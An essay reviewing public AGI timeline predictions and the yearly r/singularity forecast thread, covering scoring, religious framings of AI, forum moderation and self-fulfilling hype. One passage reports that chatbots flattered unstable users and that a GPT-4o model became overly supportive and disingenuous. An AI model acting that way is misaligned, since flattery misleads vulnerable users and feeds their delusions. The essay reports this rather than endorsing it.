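In the LessWrong review, *2025 in AI predictions*, the reviewer grades other people's predictions rather than their own. The review uses a convenience sample of public remarks, favoring specific claims about the near future. Of its twelve predictions about 2025, the reviewer marked one correct, one partially correct and the other ten false to some degree. The correct one was Gary Marcus's prediction that no single AI system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of the year.

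Only one of the twelve predictions came with a numerical probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36. The programmer Victor Taelin gave no probability, but he defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could, which made his prediction easy to mark false. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human was harder to judge, because the models of 2025 were far better than people at some things and worse at others.

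Ten of the twelve predictions missed, but the reviewer concedes that such a sample favours people with high expectations. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has also, in effect, correctly predicted that it would not arrive in 2025, but had no reason to post that prediction for the reviewer to collect.

Users of r/Futurology, another Reddit forum about the future, have posted predictions for the coming year for several years. Lugh (2024), opening the 2025 round on a separate discussion site, wrote that few people had got a lot right in the previous year's round, though most had got a certain amount right, but gave no scoring rule or tally. Many of Lugh's own predictions would be hard to score, such as that Chinese coal use "may peak" or that there "may be" a breakout consumer robot. Others could prove false, such as the prediction that a Chinese company would successfully deploy a reusable rocket.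 The one-year horizon is still an advantage over the r/singularity thread, since participants can see how they did before they post again.

### The case for posting a year anyway

Few people will write resolution criteria for fun, but posting a year takes seconds and leaves a public record with a date on it that is easy to find again. People who keep their expectations private can claim afterwards to have known all along. Armstrong and Sotala's examples of people who predict AI from hardware trends include a 1994 newsgroup post by Dani Eder, which was still available eighteen years later. Kurzweil's critics could regrade him only because he had published his predictions with dates attached.

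Informal predictions can also be specific enough to score. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a remark by the researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and defined it as AI that can replace people, for less money, in most jobs, weighted by how much power the jobs carry. The weighting would be hard to measure, but the forecast has a probability, a deadline and a definition, and it's barely longer than a forum entry. His Brier score will be about 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

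Repeated predictions are more informative than a single one, even if each gives only a year. If a user posts every year that AGI is two years away, meaning that they see a 50% chance of it arriving by then, moving the date back isn't necessarily a mistake. With a steady 30% chance of AGI arriving each year, the halfway point would always be about two years off. But at that rate, five years in a row without AGI would happen only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A user who has posted "two years" in five successive threads and is still waiting after the fifth year therefore has fairly good evidence that their dates were too early.

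## What the predictions mean to the people who make them

A predicted date in the thread could be an attempt to forecast, a way of expressing hope or fear, or a sign that the poster belongs to a group that takes AGI seriously. Someone who posts "AGI in two years" in six successive threads may just be a stubborn forecaster, but they may also have the other reasons for posting. One entry can be all of these at once, so the useful question is which of them most influences the year people write down.

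### Telling a forecast from a hope

People who are trying to forecast should change their dates in response to evidence, including evidence they don't like, while someone who posts dates only to express enthusiasm has little reason to move them later. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, for example, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. He then moved his median date from 2027 to 2028 because of events since its publication, according to thezvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

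If hope shapes the predictions, people who want AGI sooner should also predict it sooner. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts when people *should* build AGI, and their answers ranged from never to as fast as possible. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want it sooner. Someone could ask r/singularity users the same question and compare the answers with their predicted dates. But fear can produce early dates too, since a user who dreads AGI might post 2027 as a warning. If both eager and frightened users give earlier dates than people who don't much care, a simple correlation between wanting and expecting would miss the pattern. Armstrong and Sotala tested one version of the hope theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found little evidence for it.

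If users pick dates to fit in, the dates should cluster around whatever the forum considers normal. Clustering would be weak evidence of this, because people who read the same news should reach similar dates, and it's reasonable to take other people's estimates into account. A better test would compare the dates users post publicly with the dates the same users give in an anonymous poll.

Searches found no study that applies any of these tests to the yearly thread. But researchers have studied how people talk about AI on r/singularity and elsewhere, and much of that work is about religion.

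### Prophecy and salvation

Chereș, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, use the word "GPTheology" for treating ChatGPT and other AI models as semi-divine oracles. They looked for it on six Reddit forums: r/singularity, r/Futurology, r/Transhumanism, r/AskPhilosophy, r/ArtificialInteligence and r/Christianity. Their search phrases covered AI as a god, AI as a saviour, AI prophecies, and prayer or ritual. For each of these four themes, they took the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant forums, with up to ten comments per post. Removing duplicates and invalid records left 2,051 texts.

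A small language model, Llama 3 8B, then extracted the "religious or spiritual points" from each text, producing 7,857 short statements, almost four per text. A clustering program repeatedly merged the most similar statements, and the language model summarized each merged pair, until no meaningful merges remained. This left 29 trees, each with a general theme at the root and the statements from Reddit at the leaves. The researchers labelled the main clusters by the part of a religion they resembled, such as prophets, rituals or life after death.

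Of the study's themes, prophecy and salvation are the closest to the yearly thread. Some people described the singularity as a "secular eschatology", a non-religious account of the end of the world, and one user called it the "Rapture of the Nerds". People often took new AI developments as signs that prophecies were coming true. Others hoped to escape death by uploading their minds, or looked forward to a benevolent superintelligence that would abolish scarcity, work and suffering. For someone who thinks this way, "AGI 2027" might be more like a date for the Second Coming than a forecast. But the only remark the study links specifically to r/singularity is a joke about gladly serving "AI overlords" in a future where nobody has to work.

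The study can't show how common such talk is, because Chereș and colleagues collected their texts by searching for it. A Reddit search for "worship AI" will find people discussing the worship of AI even if very few users do so. The researchers' search phrases included "AI god", "pray to AI" and "Church of AI", which weakens their claim that users' own religious language confirms that the GPTheology framing arose from the discussions themselves.

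Some of the other phrases aren't religious. "Singularity is near" is almost the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book, so a complaint about his hardware estimates could have been recorded in the dataset as prophecy. "I ask AI for life advice" could describe almost anyone who uses a chatbot. The language model was told to extract religious points, so it may have found them in texts that contained none.

Measuring how common religious talk is would require a sample not filtered by topic. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) used one, taking the last 500 posts and their comments from each of 11 forums, including r/singularity. The same method would work for religious talk. If 25 of 500 posts used religious language, the estimate would be 5%, plus or minus about two percentage points, provided those posts came from a typical period.

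### Jokes and metaphors

Even an accurate count would not show how many people meant what they said. The anthropologist Beth Singler has worked on this problem for years. In *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), she analysed 181 tweets from 2014 to 2019 that contained the title phrase. More than half were about everyday good or bad luck, such as a video that drew viewers, a good Spotify playlist or a profitable day of driving for Lyft. Only 26 added anything specifically religious, such as altars or a prayer-hands emoji.

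Singler still thinks we shouldn't dismiss the tweets as jokes. Parody and metaphor can influence what people believe, and a new religious movement can gain legitimacy as more people talk in its terms, because that talk becomes a tradition to refer to. In the Farsight interview *Deus in Machina*, Singler describes a spectrum "between metaphorical and metaphysical" and says we can't prove where on it a given statement lies.

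Singler also argues in the interview that futurists absorb old religious ideas through "epistemic osmosis", whether or not they are religious. So an atheist on r/singularity could have expectations about AGI that follow a pattern borrowed from Protestant ideas about the end of the world. That seems plausible, but the pattern's origin isn't evidence for or against the predicted date.

In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) compare AI to movements that await the second coming of Christ or some other salvation from outside. Part of their case is that AGI "always seems to be in the future". This is less convincing now that Nvidia's chief executive says AGI has arrived and the specialists who disagree are arguing about a system that people can use and test.

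### A month of arguments about evidence

The Lurk Report's account of one month on r/singularity in 2026 describes a much less devout forum. Robots were the biggest topic, with 26 posts, more than 48,000 upvotes and more than 8,700 comments, and many commenters wanted proof that the machines were useful. One was tired of a Boston Dynamics robot's acrobatics and asked to see it do laundry. Another, commenting on a post about the robot maker Figure AI, said that getting robots to complete real tasks reliably is a different matter from making them.

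In a thread about a mathematical result that a model helped produce, users tried to decide whether it should change their timelines, as we'd expect if their dates are forecasts. The newsletter's writer, who signs as Chimph, says the forum's old fight between accelerationists and sceptics has become an argument over the evidence itself, and nobody agrees on which authorities count. Users claim more than the evidence supports, and sceptics demand stronger evidence once their earlier demands are met.

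Chimph considers one popular post that month, about an AGI rocket, more an expression of mood than an argument. Another thread was a joke that Anthropic would reach 100% of global GDP in 21 months, which Chimph takes as an exaggeration of a real fear about who will own the economy. The joke has a number and a deadline, like a forecast, but it would be silly to score it for accuracy.

This is one commentator's reading of one month. Chimph concentrates on threads that drew big reactions and argues that the forum now cares most about what happens when people put AI to use. Chimph doesn't explain how the threads or comments were chosen, so we can't tell from the newsletter how common sceptical talk is. The GPTheology study has the same limitation for religious talk. Both accounts could easily be accurate.

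### r/accelerate and its bans

Some enthusiasts find r/singularity too sceptical. According to Latin Times (2025), r/accelerate began as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to forums like r/singularity and r/Futurology. If the users who predict the earliest dates leave for r/accelerate, the typical date in the yearly thread will get later.

In 2025 r/accelerate's moderators announced that they had been quietly banning users with delusions about AI, more than 100 so far. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quotes the announcement, which describes people who believe they have made "some sort of incredible discovery or created a god or become a god". A moderator blamed chatbots that flatter unstable people. Latin Times adds that many of the users claimed to have found "spiritual truths" or developed "recursive AI", and that OpenAI had recently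 admitted that its GPT-4o model had become too supportive and disingenuous.

The moderators of r/singularity ban people for believing in AI gods but allow predictions such as "ASI 2029", which many outsiders would find nearly as strange. They seem to draw the line roughly at whether other people can check the claim. Everyone can watch for ASI in 2029, but nobody else can check a user's private revelation that they have created a god in a chat window. Having this rule suggests that belonging matters, because members have to stay within certain beliefs to remain in the group. The rule also gives some support to the view that the dates are forecasts, because it separates predictions from revelations.

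The evidence for this is weak. The count comes from the moderators, who also judged which users were deluded, and neither article explains how they decided. The bans are also not direct evidence of how r/singularity treats such users.

### Do confident dates make AGI seem inevitable?

Predictions can also affect what happens. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish a "strong" belief that AI is certain to transform society from a "weak" belief that it probably will. The strong belief is older than computers. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams used the rate at which coal extraction was doubling to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

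Fisher and Severini worry that the belief in AGI's inevitability reinforces itself. Companies and governments that hold it have a strong incentive to build AGI first, as Vinge pointed out in 1993, so they race. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Admitting that the outcome is uncertain leaves people more room to choose something else.

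Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes the related argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises of AGI concern a future so vague and distant that hardly anyone can check them now, so they can attract money and attention for years while making one particular future look unavoidable. The yearly thread only partly fits this description, because a prediction like "AGI 2027" expires at the end of 2027, even if people then argue about the definition. But a user who keeps replacing expired dates with later ones, without asking why the earlier predictions were wrong, ends up with a promise that nobody can check.

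Both papers are about experts, executives and investors. Reddit users don't decide how many data centres to build, so any effect of the thread is probably indirect, through what the forum's readers come to regard as normal. The format makes this worse, because a year posted on its own looks like a strong belief even when the poster is unsure. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) lists "hyperstition", roughly the idea that a fiction can come true because people believe it, among the interests of online communities concerned with accelerating AI. Someone who takes that idea seriously might welcome the thread's effect, and could post an early date in the hope of bringing AGI about.

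None of this makes a forecast insincere or wrong. A depositor who predicts that a bank will run out of money may start a run on it and still have read the accounts correctly. *AI 2027* denies in a footnote that it is attempting a self-fulfilling prophecy, and says its authors hope the events they depict don't happen. In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a commenter cites this footnote and Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI over safety. The critic replies that leaving shows Kokotajlo disagreed with the company about at least one serious matter, but not that he had stopped relying on its other assumptions. That's fair, because a sincere forecaster can still rely on inherited assumptions. But to show that the forecast is badly founded, a critic has to say which assumptions are wrong.

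Fisher and Severini accept that people can defend the weak belief, but say they have to argue that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that long-run patterns in history will hold, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. That is a lot to assume in a forecast for 2060, but a forecast of AGI in 2028 can assume much less, because a few more years of progress at roughly the recent rate might be enough.

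Early dates also have some support from people with no obvious reason to seek the forum's approval. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date for the full automation of labour in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still far later than an enthusiast would post. Researchers may have absorbed some of the same hype, but they had also watched the models improve.

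Sceptics also have a reason to take part. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the singularity is worth discussing even for people who think it very unlikely, because its impact would be so great. A user who posted "2% chance of a singularity by 2045" would be taking the idea seriously without making it sound inevitable.
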